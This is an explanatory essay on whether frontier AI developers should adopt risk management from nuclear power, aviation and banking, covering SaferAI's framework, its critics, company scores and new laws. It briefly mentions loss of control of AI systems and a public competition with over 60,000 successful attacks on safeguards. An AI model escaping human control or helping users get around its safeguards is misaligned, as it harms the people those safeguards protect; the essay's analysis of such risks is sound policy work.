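# Should frontier AI borrow risk management from nuclear power, aviation and finance?

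## What nuclear power, aviation and finance do about risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. SaferAI, a French non-profit founded by Siméon Campos, argues that the developers of these models should manage risk the way reactor operators, aircraft makers and banks do. Critics reply that AI is too new, too changeable and too general in its uses for that, or that the comparison is too loose. Judging the dispute requires knowing what the three industries do, and some accounts of their practices are wrong on important points.

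A hazard is a source of possible harm, so the radioactive fuel in a reactor is a hazard even if it never hurts anyone. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A risk tolerance is a level of risk that an operator must not exceed, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity per unit of time. Someone has to set it in advance, because a company that has already built a reactor has a motive to find its risk acceptable.

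British nuclear regulation relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of several regulated industries, Behrens and Özcan explain that a British operator must set out the plant's potential hazards and show that reducing the risks any further would cost far more than the reduction was worth. The regulator then judges each plant individually, and numerical limits play a smaller part.

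### Event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the engineering method that computes accident probabilities from chains of component failures and human errors. Early reactor engineers had no such method. They made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and put several barriers between the fuel and the public. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, nobody could calculate the safety of an ordinary power reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

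One of the main tools of PRA is the event tree. It starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works. In an invented reactor, for example, a cooling pipe breaks about once in 1,000 years. When the pipe breaks, the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, which causes the core to overheat. When the core overheats, the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, fails 1 time in 10.

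| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 1/1,000 × 99/100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 9/10 | about 1 in 110,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

So failures of this pipe damage the core once in 100,000 years (the last two rows together) and release radioactive material once in a million years. A real assessment does this for every starting event the analysts can think of and adds up the results. The method is attractive because nobody can watch a reactor for a million years, but people can watch many pipes and pumps to learn how likely each is to fail, then multiply those probabilities to estimate how often a rare accident would happen.

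The multiplication is also a source of error, because the last factor has to be the chance that containment fails *given that cooling has already failed*. Suppose that whatever disables the cooling, such as a flood, always disables the containment too. Then the 1 in 10 chance of containment failure becomes a certainty, and the chance of a release is 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times higher than before. An engineer who tested the two systems separately might see nothing unusual in either. Even if only one cooling failure in ten has such a shared cause, the chance of a release nearly doubles.

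### The nuclear benchmark

The figure people usually quote from nuclear power is 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, core damage events per reactor-year. It covers all accident sequences at a reactor combined, and it counts damage to the core whether or not any radiation reaches the public. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a core damage accident about once a century. The invented pipe above would use up a tenth of the allowance. In 1985, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety held that no single accident or issue should account for more than about a tenth of a numerical objective.

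The NRC's own documents contradict Behrens and Özcan's claim that American operators must demonstrate that they stay below the 1-in-10,000 figure for core melts. The agency began work on numerical goals after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, tried out that figure as an objective in 1983, and left it out of the final policy in 1986. The numerical objectives in that policy concern deaths. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of such death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

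The commissioners brought back the core damage figure in a memorandum of June 1990. According to the NRC history, they called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations that aim to prevent accidents, but said the uncertainties in PRA were still too large for such figures to serve as licensing requirements. In *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, Callan (1997), the NRC's most senior staff official, noted that some plants met the health objectives but would not meet the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. Although the benchmark was not a requirement, Callan reported that staff were already using it for general rules and for decisions about particular plants. The advisory committee wanted to make it a fundamental goal, but the NRC refused in 2000.

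In 1987 that committee listed the method's weaknesses as variable data, doubts about whether the data applied, a poor understanding of some of the physics, and the "inevitable incompleteness" of any analysis. It also wanted a measure of how well a plant is run, but acknowledged that nobody had yet developed one. It still concluded that regulators and companies would make more consistent decisions with PRA than without it.

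### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known risk figure is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. It comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance to manufacturers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The figure applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition. A failure condition is a state caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Milder conditions may occur more often, up to about once in 10 million flight hours for a "hazardous" condition and once in 100,000 for a "major" one.

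The limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour dates from the 1960s, when British regulators had to certify Concorde. They estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of such accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of 1 in 10 million for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 1 in a billion. The FAA states that these values are not accident-rate goals. A crash limit of 1 in a billion would be a thousand times stricter than the accident rate the regulators started from.

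The calculation also comes second to a design rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is. The FAA addresses the dependence problem by counting any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, the loss of two hydraulic lines that run side by side counts as one failure until someone shows that one event cannot cut both.

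The FAA does not quantify every risk. It considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew errors, so it asks whether pilots will recognise a problem and have time to act. It exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rules because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. Because no one can test every state of a complex, interconnected system, it accepts a disciplined development process for such systems, with more rigor where a malfunction would do more harm. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

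### Banks and value at risk

A bank's hazards are its loans and trades. The harm it has to avoid is a loss larger than its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. A trader may earn a large bonus for winning but mostly loses other people's money, so it matters a great deal who checks the trader.

The international standard is *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), published by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. It divides responsibility for risk among "three lines of defence". The people who make the loans and trades are responsible for the risks they take. A separate risk department measures and challenges those risks but does not make business decisions. Internal auditors check that the whole system works.

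A bank's chief risk officer, who heads the risk department, needs protection from colleagues whose deals he or she questions. *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, therefore gives this officer access to the board and requires the board or its risk committee to approve the officer's appointment or dismissal. The risk committee is a group of directors who oversee how much risk the bank takes. It and the audit committee should each have an independent chair from outside the bank's management, according to the regulatory information service Better Regulation. An outside accounting firm also audits the accounts.

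Banks and their supervisors also run stress tests, which don't require them to estimate how likely a bad scenario is. They pick a scenario, such as house prices falling by a third while unemployment doubles, and work out whether the bank's capital would cover the losses.

Value at risk (VaR) measures a portfolio's risk by estimating the probability of a given loss, as Bookstaber (2009), who had worked at the investment firm Bridgewater, explained to the US Congress. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99 percent is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 100. The VaR is the same whether the loss on that day would be $11 million or $5 billion. In the simplest version, an analyst calculates the profit or loss that the current portfolio would have made on each of the last 250 trading days and finds the loss that was exceeded on only two or three of those days.

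Before 2008 this was standard across the industry, and regulators used it to decide how much capital banks needed for their trading. *The Turner Review*, the UK Financial Services Authority's 2009 report on the crisis, described the method's faults. Banks often used only a year or so of data, so a calm year made future risk look low. Many models also assumed that price movements follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. On that curve, a daily loss five standard deviations (a measure of how widely results scatter) worse than average should occur about once in 14,000 years of trading. During the crisis, movements that were nearly impossible according to the models happened repeatedly.

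The models also did not account for many banks holding similar positions and trying to sell at the same time. They treated each bank as a small player whose trades did not move the market. Low measured risk encouraged banks to take more risk, which made the system more fragile. VaR readings were low in spring 2007, just before the collapse began.

The dependence problem from the event tree also arises in finance. Banks had packaged mortgages from different regions into securities, expecting good results in some places to offset losses in others. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, found that the mortgage securities were highly correlated. Borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country, which was very unlikely according to the models.

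Measurement did not necessarily cause the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explicitly declined to blame "computer models gone haywire". It faulted executives and regulators for ignoring plain warnings, such as the explosion in risky mortgage lending, and said that too often models replaced judgment and "risk management became risk justification". Some evidence suggests that better risk management helped. *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence*, by the Senior Supervisors Group of bank supervisors, reported that the firms that were coping better used many different risk measures, changed their assumptions as conditions changed and ran more effective stress tests. The report came out in March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers failed, so it covers only the earlier part of the crisis.

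The Financial Services Authority's deeper worry was that past prices may not reveal the probabilities of future ones, a problem more data would not solve. Banks would then face uncertainty, where the possible outcomes or their probabilities are unknown, rather than risk in the strict sense. Stress tests help with this, but the authority doubted that any mathematics could determine how severe a test should be.

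### What the three have in common

All three industries know roughly what their systems are for. A reactor produces power, an airliner flies within limits set out in its manual, and a bank can list the positions it holds. All three answer to an outside regulator that can withhold a licence or certificate, or demand more capital. They can also learn from records of past failures, although these records are much better for small failures than for disasters. In its 1986 policy, the NRC acknowledged a lack of direct experience with severe reactor accidents, and the FAA says that even data on component failures are typically not precise enough for accurate estimates.

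The three industries differ in how heavily they rely on risk estimates. American regulators use probabilities to supplement design rules and engineering judgment when they license reactors and certify aircraft. In banking before 2008, value at risk (VaR) was used directly to calculate how much capital a bank had to hold.

The three industries also differ in what they measure. Traders took bigger positions because their measured risk was low, whereas a pump does not become less reliable because an engineer has rated it reliable. The risk of deliberate attack is even harder to measure. The FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events it asks manufacturers to consider. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee listed sabotage among the reasons no one could show with great confidence that a large-scale fuel melt would happen much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

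## SaferAI's case for applying these methods to frontier AI

SaferAI's argument began as an attack on responsible scaling policies, which list dangerous capabilities to test for, the protections a model needs once it has them, and the conditions for a pause. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adopted one in 2023, and ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests AI models, was urging other developers to do the same. These policies were early frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they identify, assess and reduce severe risks from their models.

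Campos replied that October with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), after several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. The main complaint was that the policies set limits on capabilities but not on risk. For example, Anthropic had dismissed accident risks as "speculative" and "unlikely" without explaining what "unlikely" meant. A model could therefore pass every test without anyone knowing whether the remaining chance of a catastrophe was one in a million or one in fifty.

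Campos also objected to what the post calls the "white knight clause", which lets a developer exceed its own limits if it thinks it is safer than its rivals. Every developer can present itself as the good one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would argue that they have to be at the frontier to work out how to make AI safe, while Meta and Mistral would argue that they are stopping a few companies from gaining too much power. Campos acknowledged that Anthropic's policy had only a weak version of the clause.

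As a remedy, the post proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that a government such as China's or Russia's steals a model at Anthropic's third safety level, then the chance that the stolen model leaks or helps someone build a biological weapon. This is an event tree that uses expert judgment where a reactor engineer would use records of pump failures.

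Campos accepted that it is harder to show that risk is low for AI than for reactors. Engineers understand how reactors work and fail well enough to show that a large disaster is very unlikely, but nobody understood language models that well. Campos thought this counted against the developers, because risk management is meant to show that risk is acceptably low, and a developer that answers "we don't know" has not shown it.

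Defenders of the policies accepted some of this criticism, and the disagreement was largely about how much time governments had to tighten the rules. One defender, commenting under the post, agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but argued that putting them into law would make stricter laws easier to pass later. Campos expected dangerous models to arrive before governments had time to revise anything. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by an Anthropic researcher, defended good policies of this kind as a necessary first step. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by someone who was helping to refine the idea, held that such policies could greatly reduce risk but were no substitute for regulation.

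### Finding the risks and setting a limit

SaferAI's full proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), came out in early 2025 and is more conciliatory. It keeps the central promise of the responsible scaling policies, that *if* a model reaches a certain capability, *then* the developer will have certain protections in place. It adds a risk tolerance from which to derive both the capability level and the protections. Without one, Campos and colleagues argue, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards become less adequate.

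A developer following the framework starts by looking for risks. It reviews those already described in the literature and may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. It also arranges open-ended red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company probe the model for dangers that nobody has listed. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. Such a model might help with a biological weapon by using papers that the attacker supplies, a risk an analyst would miss by considering only what the model learned in training.

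The next stage is risk modeling, which breaks the path from a hazard to a harm into steps whose likelihood and damage analysts can estimate. The framework borrows event trees from nuclear power and also uses fault trees, which start from a failure and work backward to its possible causes. In a model of cybercrime, one step might be a criminal gang using AI to find a weakness in a company's software.

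Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, developers should publish their own, after consulting the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Where severity is hard to measure, they can describe a scenario and put a number only on its probability. The paper's example is a limit of 10 percent on the yearly chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. This limit is only an illustration, but it is lax, because at 10 percent a year such an attack would be more likely than not within seven years.

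Their comparison with aviation mistakes the FAA's figure of one in a billion flight hours for the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, which would mean one accident in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The figure applies to a single failure condition. The total allowance from which it was derived was a hundred times looser, or about one accident in 1,100 years. Campos's 2023 post had similarly treated the nuclear benchmark of 1 in 10,000 as a requirement. Neither mistake undermines the case for having a risk tolerance, but both make the older industries look more tightly bound by a single number than they are.

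### Turning the limit into something measurable

Nobody can directly measure the yearly chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so the framework uses two kinds of indicator instead. A key risk indicator (KRI) tracks the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator (KCI) tracks how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests that get through. When a model reaches a KRI threshold, the developer must meet the corresponding KCI threshold.

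According to Campos and colleagues, any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a certain hacking score would create a 10 percent yearly chance of a major cyberattack without safeguards, and that safeguards remove some share of that chance.

| Yearly chance without safeguards | Share that safeguards remove | Yearly chance that remains |
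|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 20% | 95% | 1% |

Suppose a model carries a 10 percent risk without safeguards. A developer with a tolerance of 1 percent can release it if the safeguards remove 90 percent of the risk. If the next model is twice as dangerous, the safeguards have to remove 95 percent. If nobody knows how to build safeguards that good, the developer has to stay with the less capable model. A policy with no stated tolerance lets risk rise gradually, because the developer can release the more capable model with the old safeguards and accept a 2 percent risk without ever writing that number down.

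Campos and colleagues propose finding the thresholds through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates, with stated uncertainty, from specialists. For instance, a developer could ask security experts which tasks an AI model would have to manage before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then form a test whose scores, unlike those of most AI benchmarks, would correspond to real-world risk.

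SaferAI gives a fictional example that uses a hacking test called Cybench. If a model scores 60 percent, its developer must maintain "security level 3", a grade of how well the developer protects the model from theft, to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. The Cybench score is the key risk indicator (KRI), the security level is the key control indicator (KCI), and the 1 percent yearly chance of that much damage is the risk tolerance.

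An analyst defending those numbers would have to know roughly how many criminal groups would use such a model, how much more often their attacks would succeed, how much damage each success would do, and how many of those groups would be kept out by security level 3. The example also covers only theft. A criminal who can pay for access doesn't need to steal the model, so a real version would need a second KCI for misuse by customers. The framework provides for one, such as the number of times a month users get around the model's safeguards.

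The tolerance in the example also shares a fault with value at risk. It limits how often losses may exceed $500 million but not by how much, so a loss of $600 million counts the same as a loss of $500 billion. Multiplying probability by severity, which the framework recommends in the long run, doesn't fully solve this problem. A 1 percent chance of losing $500 million and a 0.001 percent chance of losing $500 billion both come to $5 million a year, but a government might reasonably fear the second much more. It also matters whether the 1 percent applies to each developer or to all of them together. If ten developers each ran an independent 1 percent risk, the yearly chance of at least one such disaster would be nearly 10 percent, which seems a good reason to have a regulator set the total.

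Campos and colleagues admit that nobody can yet rigorously establish links like the one in the example. In a footnote they call this "challenging" with current practices. In their conclusion they go further, saying that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how AI would cause real-world harm and that existing methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that meeting the KCI thresholds keeps risk below the tolerance. This is a large concession, since the purpose of the framework is to demonstrate exactly that. A developer could still follow the steps using experts' best guesses, and outsiders could then at least dispute those guesses, which they can't do with a word like "unlikely".

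### When the safeguards fall short

If a developer can't meet a KCI threshold, the framework requires it to halt development until it can. Campos and colleagues expect this requirement to matter because few safeguards exist against the worst risks. They think a developer will, in practice, mostly have to take its safeguards as given and control risk by limiting the model's capabilities.

The hardest case is a model so clearly capable of great harm that tests of its abilities can no longer show it is safe. The developer would then need evidence that the model will not cause that harm, perhaps from examining its internal workings. Campos and colleagues call the methods that could supply such evidence "assurance processes", and wrote that as of early 2025 nobody had demonstrated one that gave strong guarantees for language models. Under a strict reading, the framework would stop development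 at that point. But it also asks developers for credible plans to create these processes, a weaker requirement that companies under commercial pressure would no doubt prefer.

SaferAI tries to limit the burden of risk management by having developers do most of the work before the final training run. A developer can set its risk tolerance, model the risks, choose thresholds and predict from earlier models which ones the new model will probably cross. During training, it then only has to measure the indicators and look for unexpected results. Starting early also lets staff make difficult decisions before they are under pressure to meet a release date. Testing has to continue during training because an AI model may be dangerous before it is finished, whereas an aircraft endangers people once it starts flying. It also has to continue after release because better tools can make a model more capable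 without further training.

The governance part comes largely from finance and resembles the banks' three lines of defence. Named senior managers are responsible for particular risks, a chief risk officer challenges their decisions, and internal and outside auditors check the process. The framework takes "just culture" from aviation, which means employees can report problems without fear of punishment. This matters at an AI company because an employee may discover a new danger by chance, and because managers tend to pass good news upward and leave out the bad.

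A company could adopt nearly all of this governance without estimating a single probability.

### How company frameworks score

In December 2025 SaferAI published a comparison of its proposal with what developers had promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria, giving quotations and reasons for their scores. The totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

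The scoring criteria follow SaferAI's own 2025 framework, and three of its authors, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, also worked on the scoring. A low score therefore shows that a company's document differs from what SaferAI recommends, not that the company's models are dangerous. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may not match what companies do. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring took subjective judgment.

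Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. Their plans for preventing loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, mostly described research they hoped to do. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, although Anthropic scored 75 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Some of the findings would trouble even readers who don't care about SaferAI's criteria. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development. Some had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Several measured their risk relative to competitors. This is the white knight problem again, because companies that use each other as the standard can all become riskier together.

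The best combined score was 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while risk analysis for AI may need methods still in development. If so, governance, which does not depend on numbers, is the easiest part of the older industries' practice to borrow.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. They tended to refer to "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk without giving measurable conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also covers twelve company policies, lists capability thresholds among their shared components, so developers do say which abilities would worry them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI also puts numbers on severity,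 defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk tolerance would also need a limit on how likely such harm may be.

SaferAI's own admission suggests that the numbers are missing partly because companies could not rigorously show that they were meeting a published tolerance. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible commitments may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. The problem remained in November 2026, when the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in AI regulation in *Guardrails for growth*. The first was "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

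### What lawmakers have taken up

Two jurisdictions now have laws that refer to these frameworks. The European Union's AI Act puts obligations on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to pause "as appropriate", so a law of this kind could reward vague promises. The law's effect depends largely on how California implements it, and the state still had choices to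 make when Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examined the law in *Trust but Verify* a year after it passed.

The White House has addressed governance through an accord with AI companies, announced on September 29, 2026. It commits the participating companies to internal controls, dedicated internal oversight, independent outside audits and board supervision, all of which are familiar in bank risk management. In a hostile opinion piece, *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) objects that the accord is voluntary and has no effective enforcement. The administration has since set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also describe three bills before Congress that would go further, each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and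 giving the government power to block dangerous models.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows most openly from the older industries. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote it and released it on November 17. He wants federal agencies to sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, the way the Department of Energy categorises nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels. The agencies would publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models, an idea Kelly takes from the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants.

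Kelly's plan would take the power to set thresholds away from the companies, which SaferAI also wants. But it borrows hazard categories from nuclear safety without also adopting probabilistic risk assessment. Its levels would pair dangerous capabilities with safeguards, much as KRI and KCI thresholds do, but the plan states no risk tolerance for judging whether the safeguards are strong enough.

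## The case that AI is too new and too general for them

SaferAI's framework, and the laws that overlap with it, assume that people can foresee most of what might go wrong with an AI model. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, disputes this in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024). She argues that risk management works when people know the possible outcomes, so it probably suited older AI, which followed precise rules. But generative AI produces endlessly varied output, and people use it in economies and organisations that nobody fully understands. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, because no rule can prevent a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

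Her example of misguided caution in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* is the early motor car. Laws in Europe and the United States required a man to walk ahead of each car waving a red flag, so cars lost their main advantage over horses, which was speed. Regulators were used to runaway horses and applied the same remedy to cars, although a car was easier for a trained driver to control than a frightened horse. The public came to rely on the flag and did not learn to live with fast traffic. In Howell's account, the danger that mattered most in the end was carbon emissions, which nobody was worrying about at the time.

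The example supports Howell's case less than it appears to. Cars went on to kill a great many people by hitting them, so the regulators had identified a real hazard but chosen a bad remedy. Brakes, driving tests and speed limits worked better, and none of them required anyone to foresee climate change. Similarly, people can foresee that an AI model might help someone write malware or build a biological weapon, even if it may also do things nobody has thought of. Howell is right that any list of risks will be incomplete, and the NRC's advisory committee admitted the same about reactors in 1987. That is a reason to keep looking for new risks, but it does not justify ignoring known ones.

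### Whether insurance avoids the problem

Howell prefers rules for particular uses of AI and ways to compensate people after something goes wrong. She thinks insurance is more constructive than risk management. But an insurer needs to estimate the risk to set a premium. If an AI accident would cost $10 billion and its yearly chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the average yearly loss is between $1 million and $100 million. An insurer may go bankrupt if it charges for the low figure, or find no customers if it charges for the high one.

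Many American insurers have responded by declining to cover AI risks. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, sees an opening for specialists and start-ups.

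Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for severe AI risks. If insurers can price those risks, AI developers and regulators can use the same estimates, and Howell's objection to risk management is much weaker. If they can't, insurance has the same problem as risk management.

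The state could instead insure the part of the risk that nobody can price. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes a scheme like the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents. This alternative to risk management therefore also borrows from the nuclear industry. Insurance works well for harms that are frequent and small enough to pay for, such as a chatbot giving customers bad advice. It helps much less with a disaster that kills thousands of people, since money can't compensate the dead and the company responsible may have gone bankrupt.

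### Forecasts without a reference class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower argument about estimates of the probability that AI wipes out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn anything from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to use a reliable theory, but nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to estimate how often huge asteroids strike.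 Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the same physics governs the huge ones.

That leaves trusting forecasters' judgment, and they disagree widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with strong general forecasting records gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

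A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same except when it is below 1 percent, and then says 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show which of them was better. Yet the second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand.

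Freitas Groff (2023) looked for reference classes anyway and got starting estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff saw these estimates as a non-speculative reason for concern, but such a wide range also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

A reader gave a better reply in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make the risk worse if nobody can estimate that risk. Part of their answer is that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom has to justify the numbers behind the demand. Campos puts the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear regulators put it on the operator. The two sides agree more than they seem to about how little anyone knows, but they disagree about who should bear the burden of proof as a result,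 and that disagreement can't be settled by forecasting.

The argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unusual events. A cyberattack costing $500 million is far less unusual than extinction, and there are plenty of records of past attacks. Reactor analysts also lacked severe accidents to count, so they used event trees, which break an accident into a sequence of steps. Whether that can be done for AI depends on how much evidence exists for each step, which varies by risk.

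Their later work puts less weight on forecasts and more on preparation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species. That November, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, backed independent audits and more openness from developers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative, but expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of its effects. They want many kinds of defence at once, centred on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover.

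Audits and resilience are worth having whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 0.01 percent. But resilience costs money, and a government deciding how much to buy will still want some idea of the risk.

### One model, countless uses

Engineers have largely settled a reactor's design before it starts running, so they can carry out a hazard and operability study. They go through the plant part by part and ask what would happen if, for example, a pipe carried no water, too much or too little. They can do this because they know how much water the pipe should carry. It is much harder to say what a general-purpose AI model should be doing at any moment. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review whose many contributors include Papadatos of SaferAI, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that frontier AI strains methods designed for bounded, predictable systems.

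In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) conclude that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation. The same model can discriminate when screening job applicants, put unsuitable content in children's stories, leak client information when drafting legal documents and write insecure code. A rule that covers all these uses can only refer to what they have in common, usually technical features such as the model's size or the computing power used. Wang and colleagues think these features are often poor proxies for harm, and that such rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would regulate uses and effects instead.

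Generality also makes testing harder. If a model only predicts loan defaults, an evaluator can test it on loans whose outcomes are known. For a general-purpose model, the evaluator has to choose some tasks and hope they resemble what people will do with it. People also change the model after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Ziosi and colleagues note that a developer may test a model with less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have.

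Unlike pumps, which fail through wear and accident, a model's safeguards face attackers who search for ways around them. Participants in one public competition made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Regulating how AI is used works well for hospitals and banks, which can lose their licences. It does little to stop a criminal gang from using a model to find weaknesses in other people's software, which is already illegal. That danger comes from what the model can do, whatever its developer intended, and the developer is best placed to test for it before release. Developers also tend to use their most advanced models internally first, where rules about customers' uses don't apply. Ziosi and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to look beyond intended uses.

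The US government has already taken the kind of blunt action against whole models that Wang and colleagues worry about. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) recounts how it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. The order applied regardless of how customers used the models, so people with harmless uses also lost access.

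The generality objection rules out certifying a model as safe for every use. It is weaker against SaferAI's proposal, which examines particular scenarios, such as a gang attacking a company. Wang and colleagues themselves want regulators to consider the entire "risk chain" behind a use, which is close to risk modeling. It makes sense for developers to answer for a few severe dangers that come from a model's abilities, and for the regulators of fields such as medicine and lending to handle the rest.

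### Reactors and bombs

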